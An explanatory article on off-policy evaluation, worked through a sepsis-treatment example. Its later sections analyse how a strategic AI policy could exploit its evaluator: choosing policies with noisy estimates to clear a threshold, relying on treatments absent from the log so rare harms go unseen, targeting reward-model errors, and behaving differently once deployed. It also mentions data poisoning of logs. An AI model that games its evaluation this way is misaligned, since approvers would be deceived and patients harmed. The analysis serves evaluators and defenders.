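# Strategic AI policies that exploit their own off-policy evaluator

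## What does off-policy evaluation measure, and what does it assume about the policy?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses statistical methods to estimate how well a decision policy would perform, using only records of decisions made by a different policy. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, whether a doctor's habits or a trained AI system. OPE matters most where trying out a new policy on people would be costly, risky or unethical, as in medicine, education and online recommendation. Its methods developed in both statistics, as part of causal inference, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) write in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in each community are often unaware of the other's publications.

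The guarantees of off-policy evaluation apply to a policy chosen without looking at the logged data. A strategic policy's behaviour depends on how it will be evaluated, either because the system reasons about the evaluation or because optimization favoured versions that score well. Whether the guarantees still hold for such a policy depends on how they were derived.

### The setting

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a recurring test case. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that treatment proceeds in stages, the outcomes are serious and large hospital databases exist. The AI Clinician and related systems learned from intensive-care records when to give intravenous fluids and when to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Suppose a hospital has a simplified system of this kind that only chooses between the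 two treatments, and wants to know how patients would fare under its recommendations before treating anyone that way.

Each record in the hospital's log has three parts. The context x is what the record contains about the patient before treatment, here only whether the case is mild or severe. The action a is the treatment, and the reward r is the outcome, 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not. The clinicians' past behaviour is the logging policy, written μ(a | x): the probability that they chose treatment a for a patient of type x. The AI system is the target policy, π(a | x). Its value is the expected reward if the hospital deployed it:

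V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a)

Here p(x) is the share of patients of type x, and q(x, a) is the average reward of treatment a for such patients. The value is a forecast about new patients. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish this forecast from the retrospective question of whether a particular past patient would have lived under another treatment. Answering the retrospective question requires stronger causal assumptions.

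The difficulty is that the log contains the outcome of the treatment each patient received and nothing about the alternative. The AI system in this invented example favours vasopressors more than the clinicians did:

| Record | Patient | Treatment | Reward | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | fluids | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | mild | fluids | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
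| 3 | mild | vasopressor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | severe | fluids | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | severe | vasopressor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The last column holds the importance weight, w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x). Record 3 has a weight of 3 because the system would give a mild patient vasopressors three times as often as the clinicians did, so each such record counts as three.

### Four estimators on five records

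Importance sampling (IS) multiplies each reward by its weight and averages over the n records:

IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ = (0.5 + 0.5 + 3 + 0 + 1.5) / 5 = 1.1

A survival rate of 110 per cent is impossible, but the arithmetic is correct. The weights in this small log add up to 6 instead of 5 because mild patients received vasopressors more often than the 0.2 probability would suggest. The estimate also depends on how the hospital codes the outcome. If it codes survival as 0 and death as −1, the same log gives −0.1, or a survival rate of 90 per cent.

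Self-normalized importance sampling (SNIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

SNIS = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ = 5.5 / 6 ≈ 0.92

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every reward shifts the estimate by that constant. Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the estimate is somewhat biased in small samples, but that the bias fades as the log grows because the average weight has an expected value of 1. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. They found that none was best overall, but the self-normalized versions tended to be more accurate than the plain ones.

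The direct method dispenses with weights. It fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of each treatment, and averages the predictions over the treatments that the target policy would choose. Suppose that a model fitted on other patients predicts survival rates of 0.9 with fluids and 0.7 with vasopressors for mild cases, and of 0.3 and 0.5 for severe ones. Under the AI system a mild patient then has a predicted survival rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, and a severe patient one of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.45. With three mild patients and two severe ones:

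DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) = (3 × 0.78 + 2 × 0.45) / 5 ≈ 0.65

This number does not depend on the rewards in the five records. If the model is wrong, the hospital cannot change the error in the estimate by adding more records to the average.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct it, adding the weighted average of the model's errors:

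DR = DM + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) = 0.648 + (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.9 − 0.15 + 0.75) / 5 ≈ 0.97

More than half of the correction comes from record 3, whose patient survived when the model had predicted a 70 per cent chance of survival. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) expresses the bias as the average of the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the logging probabilities. If the model overrates survival by 0.1 and the logging probabilities are off by 10 per cent, the bias is about 0.01. The estimator is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either error is zero.

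They also tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, treating class labels as actions and revealing the loss of only one randomly chosen label per example. Because they made this random choice themselves, they knew the logging probabilities. IS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error. The direct method, which relied on a linear model too simple for the data, had a much larger bias.

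The four estimates for the AI system range from 0.65 to 1.1, while the survival rate in the log is 0.8. Five records are far too few to decide anything, but this kind of disagreement is typical. A few records with large weights can dominate IS and related estimators, errors in the model can bias the direct method, and the doubly robust estimator is affected by both problems, though less strongly.

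### Why importance sampling is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the logs that the hospital might have collected equals the true value. For IS the proof takes two lines:

E[IS] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · q(x, a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a) = V(π)

The first line gives the expected contribution of a single record. This step requires the policy to be "fixed", meaning that π(a | x) is the same whichever log the hospital draws. The second line cancels μ(a | x), which is valid as long as μ(a | x) is nonzero wherever π(a | x) is positive.

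To see the cancellation in the severe patients, suppose their true survival rates are 0.5 with vasopressors and 0.3 with fluids. Half of them receive vasopressors and contribute 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, while the other half receive fluids and contribute 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The mean of the two is 0.45, which equals the survival rate that the AI system would achieve.

The proof fails if the system's probabilities depend on the log. If somebody raises the probability of vasopressors only when the patients who received them happened to survive, large weights coincide with lucky rewards, and the average of weight times reward no longer equals the quantity in the first line.

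### The textbook assumptions

Uehara and colleagues list three conditions under which the value can be recovered from the log at all.

μ cancels only if the clinicians had some chance of choosing every treatment that the AI system might choose, for every type of patient. This condition is called support, or weak positivity. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that every treatment has a minimum probability, and identifies a very small minimum as a primary source of large weights and high variance. For example, a treatment that clinicians chose once in a thousand cases satisfies weak positivity, but a policy that always chooses it gives each record of that treatment a weight of 1,000.

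Consistency requires that the recorded reward be the result of the recorded action, unaffected by what happened to other patients. This can fail in hospital data because, as Zhao remarks, an entry may document that a drug was ordered but not whether the patient received it.

The last condition is that there is no hidden confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded context, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared under either one. This fails when clinicians act on things they see but the database doesn't record. Suppose that half of the severe patients look worse than the rest, in ways that aren't recorded, and survive 30 per cent of the time under either treatment, while the other half survive 70 per cent of the time. Clinicians give vasopressors to four in five of those who look worse and to one in five of the others. In the log, severe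 patients survive at a rate of 38 per cent with vasopressors and 62 per cent with fluids. IS therefore estimates that severe patients would survive at a rate of 0.62 under a system that always gives fluids, when the true rate is 0.5. A larger log would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

IS also needs the logging probabilities. An online platform that randomizes can record them. Clinicians don't record such probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them, and small errors in small probabilities cause large errors in the value estimate. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, give an example in which the true probability of the logged action is 0.06 and the estimated probability is 0.05. If everyone survives, the expected estimate for a policy that always takes that action is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 instead of 1. They limit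 this error by never dividing by less than a chosen floor. With accurate probabilities and non-negative rewards, such a floor can lower the expected estimate but cannot raise it above the true value.

Estimated probabilities can give a better IS estimate than the true ones. In the five records, one of the three mild patients received vasopressors, a frequency of 0.33 where the true probability is 0.2. Using the observed frequencies instead of the true probabilities changes the mild patients' weights to 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, and the IS estimate falls from the impossible 1.1 to 0.9. This corrects for the chance surplus of vasopressors in this log. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, prove that the improvement is general for IS in large samples, because dividing by estimated probabilities works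 like adding a doubly robust correction. In small samples, using estimated probabilities introduces bias.

### Effective sample size and long sequences

Unbiasedness concerns the average over many logs, and the hospital has one. How far a single estimate may stray depends largely on how unequal the weights are, and the usual summary of that inequality is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

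ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the five records, the ESS is 36 / 12 = 3, or 60 per cent of the log. If all weights are equal, the ESS equals the number of records, and if one weight is far larger than the rest, it approaches 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows a rule from the statistician Art Owen and recommends rejecting any estimate whose ESS is below 1 per cent of the log. The ESS does not depend on the rewards and uses only the weights of records that are in the log, which limits its use as a warning.

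A better estimator cannot remove all the error that unequal weights cause. Uehara and colleagues give a formula for the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions about the data. The formula includes the squared weights multiplied by the randomness of the rewards.

So far each patient has received one treatment, but real sepsis care is a sequence of decisions. The probability of a sequence is a product, so the weight of a patient's record is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose that at each of 100 decisions the clinicians choose the standard dose with probability 0.9 and the AI system chooses it with probability 0.99. The two policies look almost alike, with a ratio of only 1.1 for the standard dose, but a patient who received that dose every time has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

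Under the AI system, 37 per cent of patients would be of this kind, compared with about one in 38,000 under the clinicians. A log of 10,000 patients will therefore most likely contain none of them, and the estimate then omits more than a third of what the system would do. If one does appear and survives, that patient's weight of 13,800, divided by 10,000, adds nearly 1.4 to the estimated survival rate, although a real survival rate cannot exceed 1. The effective sample size, computed from the true probabilities, is about two patients. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

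Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to the time it arrived, which helps when rewards arrive during a stay but not when the reward is survival at the end. Another is to replace the product of ratios with a single ratio, which divides how often the target policy would bring patients into a given state and treat them in a given way by how often the logging policy did. This removes the exponential growth, but only if the recorded state contains everything from the past that affects the future (the Markov assumption). Uehara and colleagues explain that without such structure the exponential dependence is unavoidable. The assumption is strong in a hospital, and Zhao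 warns against treating it as proof that confounding has been eliminated.

### The policy as something given

In their review, Uehara and colleagues take the target policy as given, and none of their three conditions concerns where it came from. Jiang and Li observe that people often compute the target policy from data, and they require that it not depend on the records used in the estimate, for both IS and the doubly robust estimator. The reward model must also be independent of those records, although the policy and the model may share a dataset. The standard precaution is to split the log, developing the policy and the model on one part and estimating the value on the rest.

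Error bounds have the same restriction. Strehl and colleagues derive a bound for a fixed policy, then widen it to cover every policy in a finite set. They describe evaluating a policy on its own training data as an important open problem. The temptation to do so is considerable in medicine, where, according to Zhao, researchers in acute care commonly train on just one or two intensive-care databases.

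Splitting the log protects against a policy that depends on the records, but not against one that depends on the estimator. Suppose a developer knows that the hospital will use IS, or knows which reward model it will use, and chooses a policy before anyone draws the log. The two-line proof still holds for that policy if its conditions are met. But the developer's choice of policy determines how large the weights become, whether the clinicians ever tried the treatments it recommends, and how heavily the estimate depends on the reward model where that model has little data. The theory treats all of these as given, which is reasonable only if the process that produced the policy ignored both the log and the estimator.

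## What changes when the policy is chosen with the evaluator in view?

Suppose the hospital receives three sepsis policies for evaluation. A committee of doctors wrote the first from a treatment guideline before anyone had seen the log. A developer chose the second by generating 1,000 candidate policies, computing the IS estimate of each from the log, and submitting the one with the highest estimate. The third comes from an AI system that knows how the hospital evaluates policies and sets its treatment probabilities accordingly.

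Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) observe in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that much of the early work on evaluation assumes a policy fixed before the evaluation. The committee's policy meets this assumption, but the developer's does not because it depends on the log. A different set of patients could have produced a different winner, whether or not the developer meant to take advantage of that.

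The AI system chooses its policy based on the evaluation method, but not necessarily on the logged data, so the policy's importance sampling (IS) estimate can still be unbiased. The system can instead choose a policy whose estimate is very noisy, recommend treatments that the clinicians never gave, or behave differently after deployment.

### Selection without intent

Write V̂(π) for the IS estimate of a policy and π̂ for the candidate with the highest estimate. For each candidate on its own, the average of V̂(π) over all possible logs equals V(π). For the winner, a different relation holds:

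E[V̂(π̂)] = E[max V̂(π)] ≥ max V(π) ≥ E[V(π̂)]

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate in any log is at least as high as the estimate of the candidate that is truly best. The second holds because the winner's true value cannot exceed the best candidate's. The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, unless the same candidate has the highest estimate in every log. The derivation applies to any unbiased estimator and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auction bidders who win because they overestimated the prize, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

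Suppose that all 1,000 candidates have a true survival rate of 0.80, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's estimate is therefore too high by an average of 3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16, so the hospital expects 96 per cent of patients to survive when the true figure is 80 per cent. No exact formula exists for the average of the largest draw, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists several approximations. The simplest is the upper bound σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation. Here it gives 0.19.

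The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.08 for ten to 0.13 for a hundred and 0.24 for a million. But it grows in proportion to the noise, so raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.075 increases it as much as testing a thousand times as many candidates.

Both assumptions in the example make the effect larger than it would usually be. Estimates from the same log share many of their errors, and an error shared by all candidates does not affect which one wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate falls by half, to 0.08. Real candidates also differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report from simulations that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If the true survival rates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the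 errors, the winner's estimate is on average 0.11 too high, but the winner is also on average 0.11 better than the average candidate. Choosing the highest estimate is then a sensible way to find a good policy, even though that estimate tends to overstate the policy's survival rate.

An analyst who knows how the developer searched can estimate the bias and subtract it. This is harder when the AI system chose the policy, because there may be no list of candidates and no record of how it chose among them.

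### What a second log can correct

Evaluating the winning policy on separate records, as is usually done by splitting the log, removes this upward bias. On a second log of the same size, the developer's policy would get an average estimate of 0.80, still with a standard deviation of 0.05. According to Bastani and colleagues, the developer may even look at the patients' characteristics in the second log, as long as their treatments and outcomes stay hidden.

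The second log provides this protection only once. If a developer evaluates 20 policies of equal value on it and reports the best result, the log becomes another selection set. With independent errors, the reported estimate would be about 0.09 too high.

A second log is much less useful if the estimate comes from a predictive model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies, and found that all but two used a model to fill in unobserved outcomes. The usual justifications were that the model was accurate on unseen data, that the historical treatments were random, that the model family was flexible enough to contain the truth, or that the policy was chosen on one sample and evaluated on another. Bastani et al. give an example in which all of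 these conditions hold, yet the reported gain is spurious and can be arbitrarily large.

Two models fitted to different samples can make the same mistake. Flexible models need regularization, which pulls predictions based on little data toward a default such as the overall average. Suppose that in some rare group of patients the true survival rate is 0.6 with fluids and 0.5 with vasopressors, but clinicians seldom gave this group vasopressors. The model predicts the rate for fluids correctly, but regularization pulls its prediction for vasopressors up to 0.7. A policy chosen with this model gives the group vasopressors, which is predicted to raise the survival rate by 0.1 but actually lowers it by 0.1. If the hospital then fits a new model to a second log of the same size, that model has just as little data on vasopressors in this group, so it will make roughly the same error and again predict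 a gain.

The authors tested how much this matters in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where officials match refugees to cities to raise employment. They built the simulated data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published matching algorithm and evaluation method still reported gains of around 60 per cent, comparable to the 22 to 75 per cent that earlier studies reported on real data. This does not mean the real gains were zero. After the authors shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of the earlier studies developed estimates that don't rely on an outcome model, to establish the gains more rigorously.

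### Guarantees for one policy and for all policies

Another way to deal with selection is to make the estimates accurate for every candidate at once. An ordinary, or pointwise, guarantee concerns one policy at a time. For any given π, it holds that

Pr( |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A uniform guarantee concerns a whole class of policies, Π:

Pr( |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε for every π in Π ) ≥ 1 − δ

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the pointwise guarantee at 95 per cent has a margin of ±0.098. It applies to each candidate separately, so on a typical log about 50 of the estimates lie outside their margins. The candidate with the highest estimate is almost certain to be one of them, since the probability that its estimate is within 0.098 of the truth is about one in a hundred billion. To cover all candidates together at 95 per cent, the hospital can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error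 among them, which widens the margin to about ±0.20. Narrowing it to ±0.098 again would require a little over four times as many records.

A thousand candidates require only four times as many records, because the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The policy class must still be limited. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) point out that guarantees of this type no longer apply to large neural networks that can fit the log perfectly. They consider a log with two possible actions and imagine that every logged action had been the opposite one. The best policy would be the same, but a flexible policy trained to maximize the IS estimate would change, because training raises the probability of whichever action was logged with a positive reward. This is one way propensity overfitting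 arises, where the estimate rises because different records receive weight. Their formal results concern how well the trained policy performs, and on that measure, methods that first fit a reward model did better than methods that maximize the IS estimate directly.

*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) derives how much data a uniform guarantee requires for sequences of decisions. At each of H decisions, a patient is in one of S recorded states and receives one of A treatments, followed by a reward between 0 and 1. The estimator records how often each treatment led from one state to another and what reward followed, then uses these frequencies and rewards to calculate the value of any policy.

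The uniform guarantee requires the clinicians in the log to have had some chance of reaching every state that any policy could reach, whereas a guarantee for a single policy requires them to have covered only what that policy would do. The amount of data needed depends on d_m, the smallest nonzero probability that a patient in the log is in a particular state and receives a particular treatment at a particular step.

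The table below applies the formulas to a hospital with 10 decisions, 100 states and two treatments. It assumes the most even coverage possible, with d_m = 1/200, and a permitted error of 1 on a total reward between 0 and 10. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between rows are informative.

| Policies covered by the guarantee | Patients needed | In the example |
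|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H² / (d_m ε²) | 20,000 |
| All policies with nearly the highest estimate | H³ / (d_m ε²) | 200,000 |
| All deterministic policies | H³S / (d_m ε²) | 20 million |
| All policies, including random ones | H⁴S / (d_m ε²) | 200 million |

The increase from 20,000 to 20 million patients comes from the number of policies. A deterministic policy picks one of two treatments for each of 1,000 combinations of state and step, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10³⁰¹. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to 1,000, so the requirement rises by the same factor. Yin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no estimator can guarantee accuracy for all deterministic policies with fewer than about H³ / (d_m ε²) patients.

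The uniform guarantee could not be checked directly in simulation, because even a small problem has too many policies to test. The simulation instead used a problem with two states and two actions and measured how far the policy with the highest estimate fell short of the best policy. With the number of patients held constant, the error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to the number of decisions, while this shortfall grew in proportion to the number of decisions raised to the power 1.5. Both results match the paper's formulas.

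The 2020 results left open whether covering every policy requires the extra factor of S. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) shows that it does for any method that works by estimating the transition probabilities, at least when those probabilities don't change over time. With 100 states, covering all deterministic policies takes about 100 times as much data as covering only those with nearly the highest estimated value. The proof relies on a worst-case policy that collects rewards in states whose estimated probability is too high and collects none in states where it is too low. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the hospital can rule this out only by estimating every transition probability accurately.

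A developer who pushes the estimate close to its maximum ends up with a policy covered by the guarantee that needs less data. But an AI system that wants a score just high enough for approval, while pursuing some other aim, may choose a policy whose estimate is well below the maximum. The hospital would then need the guarantee that covers all policies.

When a uniform guarantee holds, how the policy was chosen does not matter, because the guarantee accounts for the worst policy in the class. But the guarantee requires broad coverage, a finite set of states that captures everything relevant about the patient, and a system that behaves the same way after deployment as it did during evaluation.

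### What the system knows

The weaknesses a strategic policy can exploit depend on what information about the evaluation is available to the system or the process that produced it. The last column of the table describes what would happen if the hospital collected new records from the same clinicians and evaluated the same policy again.

| Knowledge | What it allows | Would new records repair it? |
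|---|---|---|
| The estimator's formula and the approval threshold | Choosing a policy with a noisy estimate | Partly. A lucky result is unlikely to recur, but the new estimate is just as noisy unless the new log is much larger. |
| The logging policy | Choosing treatments that the clinicians never gave | No. The new records lack the same treatments. |
| The logged sample | Favouring treatments whose recorded patients happened to do well | Yes, if the policy stays fixed and the hospital uses the new log once. |
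| The fitted reward model | Favouring treatments that the model overrates | Only errors due to chance, and only if the hospital refits the model. |
| Signs that an evaluation is under way | Behaving differently after deployment | No. The new estimate concerns the same test behaviour. |

Knowing the formula matters most when approval depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital approves any policy with an estimated survival rate above 0.85. A policy with a true rate of 0.80 passes 0.6 per cent of the time if its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02, and 31 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.10. Requiring the policy to also pass on a second log would reduce the higher pass rate from 31 per cent to about 10 per cent.

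Under a different approval rule, the same knowledge can make a policy easier to evaluate. Bastani and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, design an optimizer that accounts for the significance test its policy must pass. The test uses a z-score, the estimated improvement over current practice divided by its standard error. The policies with the highest expected z-score stay close to the logging policy and make a small improvement that can be estimated reliably. The policy with the largest expected improvement can have a very noisy estimate, and under somewhat unusual conditions its expected z-score even falls toward zero as the number of patients grows. The optimizer is strategic in that it shapes the policy to suit the evaluator, but a noisy estimate lowers the policy's chance of passing the test.

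Somebody familiar with the hospital's guidelines could guess part of the logging policy without seeing any records, such as which treatments clinicians never give to mild cases. The log contains no evidence about how such a treatment affects mild cases, so the direct method relies on its model's guess and importance sampling has no records to weight. More data from the same clinicians would not help unless they started giving the treatment to some of these patients, which would change the logging policy and may be unethical.

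To target the fitted model's errors deliberately, a system must know where they are, which requires a better source of information than the model itself, such as medical knowledge not captured in it. An optimizer can exploit the errors without locating them, because the treatments with the highest predictions are overrated on average.

The knowledge doesn't have to be explicit in the other cases either. Suppose a developer discards every policy that fails the hospital's evaluation, builds new ones from those that pass, and repeats this for many rounds with a new log each time. Luck in one log doesn't carry over to the next, but missing treatments and systematic model errors do. Policies that benefit from these flaws keep passing, so the process can end with a policy suited to the evaluator's weaknesses even though nobody involved knew what they were.

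The evaluator obtains the target probabilities by presenting the system with logged patients and recording what it would do. A system with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize an evaluation, could answer differently for real patients. The estimate may then be accurate for a policy that the hospital never deploys.

### Adaptive people and corrupted logs

Evaluation can also go wrong even if the policy doesn't exploit its evaluator, because the people subject to the policy respond to it. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank whose customers change their finances to qualify for a loan. Suppose paying off a debt would raise an applicant's chance of approval from 0.2 to 0.7. In the paper's model, the applicant pays it off if the gain of 0.5 outweighs the effort, which varies from person to person.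 A new lending policy therefore changes the distribution of applicants' characteristics, so p(x) in the formula for the value depends on π. Records collected under the old policy describe people who adapted to that policy rather than to the new one.

Their solution is for the bank to record each applicant's original characteristics and give each rejected applicant at least two personal recommendations, with the chance of approval under each. Applicants' choices show how difficult change is for them, and a doubly robust estimator uses this to predict how they would respond to another policy. The method assumes, among other things, that applicants consider only the recommended changes and that their sensitivity to this difficulty follows a particular distribution.

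A separate threat is an attacker who alters the logged data and leaves the target policy alone. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* that small alterations can cause large errors in many existing estimators.

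## How can a policy benefit from an estimate with high variance?

When the hospital approves any policy whose estimated value clears a fixed threshold, a noisy estimate helps a policy whose true value is below that threshold. The hospital rejects the policy whether its estimate falls slightly or far below the threshold, so very low estimates do it no extra harm, while an occasional very high one gets it approved. A policy whose true value is well above the threshold gains nothing from noise, because a precise estimate would pass almost every time.

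### The threshold gamble

Suppose the hospital approves any policy with an importance sampling (IS) estimate of at least 0.6, and a developer submits a policy with a true survival rate of 0.3. Rewards are 0 or 1, so the estimate can't be negative. If it reached 0.6 in more than half of all possible logs, its average would exceed 0.3, which contradicts unbiasedness. This is Markov's inequality:

Pr(V̂ ≥ c) ≤ V / c = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

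To pass half the time, a policy needs an estimate of exactly 0.6 in half of all logs and 0 in the rest. A single all-or-nothing record could produce this, but a log of many independent records cannot. *Sharp Tail Bounds Beyond Twice the Mean* (2026) cites a recent proof that with n independent records the pass rate is at most 1 − (1 − V/(cn))ⁿ, where c is the threshold and V the true value, as long as c is not too close to V. For 500 records the limit is 39 per cent. The formula is a special case of a conjecture Samuels made in 1966, and *On Samuels' Conjecture* (2026) presents a general proof of that conjecture.

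A policy can reach this limit by relying on a rare treatment. Suppose clinicians gave a drug to one patient in 300, that 30 per cent of the patients who receive it survive, and that the policy gives it to everyone. Each record with the drug has a weight of 300 and every other record has a weight of 0. In a log of 500 patients, each treated survivor adds 300 / 500 = 0.6 to the estimate, so one is enough for approval. The log has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one treated survivor, and otherwise the estimate is 0.

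If clinicians had given the same drug to half of their patients, the weights would be 2 and the standard deviation of the estimate about 0.03. The policy would then need an estimate more than nine standard deviations above its true value, which would practically never happen. The policy's value is the same in both cases, which differ only in how rare the drug is in the log.

Self-normalized importance sampling (SNIS) gives the policy worse odds in this example. The SNIS estimate equals the survival rate among the few patients who received the drug, and it reaches 0.6 in about 16 per cent of logs.

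To pick the best weight, the developer has to know the size of the log and the threshold. The developer also has to find a treatment of roughly the right rarity. This is easier with sequences of decisions, where large weights arise even if no single decision is unusual.

### Resubmission

A developer whose policy fails can wait for a new log and submit it again. Under Markov's limit, a policy that passes half the time has a chance of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent of passing at least once in three tries. The table gives the limits for a threshold of 0.6, with 500 independent records in each log:

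| True value | Markov's limit, one try | Limit with 500 records, one try | Limit with 500 records, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 57% | 92% |

Fresh data doesn't help here. It corrects the estimate of a policy that a developer picked because it did well on an earlier log, but the policy with the rare drug was fixed before anyone collected the data, and each of its three estimates is already unbiased. The distortion comes from stopping at the first success. If the hospital pooled the three logs into one of 1,500 records, the policy would need three survivors instead of one, and its chance of approval would be about 19 per cent. A developer who expected the pooling could look for a drug three times as rare and restore the chance to 39 per cent.

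A policy gains more from the gamble when the threshold is close to its true value. In the earlier example, a policy with a true survival rate of 0.80 passed a threshold of 0.85 31 per cent of the time when the noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. An estimate that depends on a few very large weights can raise this to 61 per cent.

### A harm too rare to appear in the log

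Markov's inequality holds only if the estimate can't be negative. When rewards can be negative, a policy can be arbitrarily bad and still pass the evaluation most of the time.

Suppose clinicians choose between a safe dose with a reward of 1 and a dangerous dose with a reward of −100, and give the dangerous dose by mistake in one case in 1,000. The value of their policy is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899. The policy under evaluation gives the dangerous dose half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5.

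A record with the safe dose has a weight of 0.5 / 0.999 ≈ 0.50, and a record with the dangerous dose has a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. In a log of 500 patients, the estimates depend almost entirely on how many received the dangerous dose:

| Patients with the dangerous dose | Probability | IS | SNIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 30% | −99.5 | −66.4 |
| 2 | 8% | −199.5 | −79.8 |
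| 3 or more | 1% | −299.5 or less | −85.6 or less |

The IS estimates average −49.5 when weighted by their probabilities, as the proof of unbiasedness requires, but no single log produces an estimate close to that. Most logs give a mildly positive number, and the rest give one that is far too negative. These errors cancel only across all possible logs, whereas the hospital bases its decision on one log, which has a 61 per cent chance of containing no sign of the harm.

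If the hospital approves any policy with an estimate above 0, this one passes 61 per cent of the time on the first try and 94 per cent of the time within three tries. If clinicians gave the dangerous dose only once in 10,000 cases, the policy would still have a value of −49.5, but it would pass 95 per cent of the time on the first try.

An action with probability p is absent from n records with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least one half if p is below roughly ln(2) / n. With 500 records, a harmful action therefore has at least an even chance of being absent if it occurs in fewer than about one case in 720. This calculation comes from Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill's *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, whose example is a rare beneficial action. In that example, importance sampling usually rejects the better policy because the action is usually missing from the records.

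### What the diagnostics show

The log usually doesn't include the dangerous dose, and the standard checks on the estimate then look perfect. Every record contributes the same amount, so the sample variance is zero. All weights are equal, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 500 out of 500.

Both checks use only the weights that occur in the log. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) also gives the original definition of the ESS, which is the number of records divided by the expected squared weight under the true probabilities. By that definition, the ESS is 500 / 250 = 2 records instead of 500. The paper's bound on the variance then allows a standard deviation of up to about 71, almost exactly the true figure. An online platform that records its own probabilities could do this calculation, but the hospital would have to estimate the probability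 of the dangerous dose from a log in which nobody received it.

The average weight is the only statistic from the log that looks wrong. Its expected value is 1, but here it is 0.50 because half of what the policy would do does not appear in the log. SNIS divides by this average, so its estimate no longer shows the discrepancy.

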